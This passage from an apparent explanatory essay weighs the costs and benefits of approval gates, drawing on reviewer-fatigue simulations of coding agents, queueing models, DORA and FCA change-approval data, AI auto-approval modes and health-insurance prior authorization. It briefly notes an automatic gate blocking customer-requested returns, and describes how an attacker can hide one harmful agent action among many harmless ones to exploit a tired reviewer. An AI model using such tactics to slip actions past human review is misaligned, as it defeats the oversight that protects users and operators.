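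*Oversight Has a Capacity* produces the same effect in a simulation with 125 coding-agent actions. In one version, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. Asking the reviewer about 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about every action let 57% through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. These figures depend on the assumed rate of fatigue.

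Even reviewers who never tire may check less when they are busy. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer for whom each minute spent on one draft delays everything else in the queue. The best policy is to check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

θ / (κ × *K*),

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would then pass drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of an error without checking them. This is a reasonable way to use scarce time, but a manager who has promised to read everything would be breaking that promise.

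Delay also grows faster than the workload. In the queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If each review takes as long as before, going from 50% busy to 90% multiplies the wait by nine. A gate that delays each rule by two days in a quiet month could delay it by 18 days in a busy one. AWS advises organisations to monitor how many requests are waiting, which would give some warning of longer delays.

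*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends coordinating the questions that several agents send to one person and charging each question for the attention it uses. Reviewing the insurer's 20 minor rules uses attention that would otherwise prevent $1,500 of losses elsewhere, so the charge would be $75 per review. Each review prevents only $50 of losses, so the insurer should drop the new gate even if the manager's time is free.

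### What approval costs software teams

The best-known evidence on formal approval in software comes from *State of DevOps 2019*, a survey by DORA, a research team at Google Cloud. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find that more approvals were linked to slower work and to larger, less frequent releases, which it considers riskier.

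The survey cannot show that approval caused the poor performance. DORA questioned people at one point in time, recruited many of them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and looked for correlations. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after a release goes wrong, so poor performance may have led to the approvals. Its definition of performance also includes speed, so an approval step can make a team look worse even if it prevents failures. The lack of a correlation between approvals and failures is more informative, but organisations with fragile software may have both more approvals and more failures, which would hide any benefit.

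DORA still recommends that a teammate review each change during development, supported by automatic tests. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns against treating every change the same way and suggests measuring how long changes wait. These recommendations may need updating for AI-written code. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. If more changes are bad than in 2019, a good gate is worth more.

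Some approval boards in financial firms may do very little. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. The firms' boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. A board that rejects nothing may still prevent some bad changes if teams prepare more carefully because they know they will face it.

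Emergency changes, for which firms rush some of the usual checks, led to a new incident only 1.5% of the time. The FCA notes that staff may not have logged a new incident if one was already open, so this is weak evidence that the checks are unnecessary. The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. The problem may therefore be boards that approve nearly everything, rather than oversight in general.

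For coding agents, Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic describes no control group, and these users chose auto mode themselves. Developers who were already productive, or whose work was easy to delegate, may have been more likely to choose it. Someone may also still have to review the extra pull requests. But even if auto mode caused only a fifth of the difference, manual approval would still reduce the number of pull requests these teams ship by about 5%.

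Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often under Auto-review than under manual approval. At one minute per interruption, the 720 requests in their example would take 12 hours of a developer's time under manual approval and three minutes under Auto-review, not counting the time to get back to work.

### Waiting and refusals in health insurance

US health insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment, a practice known as prior authorization. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses 2025 figures from 14 large insurers.

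| Type of plan | Standard requests refused | Appealed refusals overturned | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 1 day |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 1 day |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% | 0.9 days |

If refusals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers would have wrongly refused about 7% to 8% of all requests, not far from the 10% in the gate example. The true figure is probably lower, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal strong cases, and some of the original requests lacked documents that the appeal supplied.

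A median of one day does not rule out much longer waits in the slowest cases. Insurers had 14 or 15 days to answer a standard request. In a July 2025 poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their care in the previous two years. For someone in pain, this delay can be a much larger part of *h* than the reviewer's salary.

An earlier KFF analysis of Medicare Advantage found that insurers with more requests per member refused a smaller share of them, so the number of refusals per member was about the same. The extra requests seem to have added paperwork and waiting but few refusals, though they may also have discouraged doctors from ordering treatments of little value. Some insurers now exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. This removes the gate where it seldom changes the outcome, and is a good policy if the earlier approvals were correct.

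### Good rules that nobody adopts

An insurer that activates a bad rule will probably hear about it eventually, but nobody complains when a manager rejects a good one, because the customers who would have been paid sooner never learn that it existed. Managers who expect blame for bad rules but not for missing good ones therefore have good reason to reject any rule they doubt. If they rejected 30% of good rules instead of 10%, the gate would cost $1,575 per candidate rule. It would then not be worth having even if it caught every bad rule, because bad rules cost an average of only $1,000 per candidate.

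A rule also brings no benefit while it waits for approval. If approval takes a month instead of two days, the gate's cost rises from $625 to about $1,000, which is more than the $800 it saves at a catch rate of 80%. Many of the helpful alert changes at Vanderbilt waited far longer than a month. Automatic gates can also hold back useful actions. POLAR, for example, lowered agents' scores on retail tasks by blocking returns that customers had asked for.

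People may respond to a slow gate by submitting many rules together, similar to how teams in the DORA survey made larger releases. If each rule has a 5% chance of being bad, a package of 10 has a 40% chance of containing at least one bad rule. A manager who can only accept or reject the whole package must either activate the bad rule or reject the good ones too.

The insurer could estimate how many good rules it is losing by running a random sample of rejected rules on new claims. The software would record what each rule would have done, while handlers decided the claims as usual. An investigator would then have to establish which result was right, because comparing the rules only with the handlers' decisions would repeat any bias in those decisions.

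For some rules, the insurer or hospital should activate first and review afterwards. Suppose a hospital's system drafts a warning about a dangerous drug combination. A correct warning prevents $200,000 of harm, while a wrong one wastes $2,000 of nurses' time before someone switches it off. With the other figures unchanged, a gate that caught every bad warning would save an average of $100 per rule, but if it also rejected one good warning in 10, that would cost an average of $19,000 per rule.
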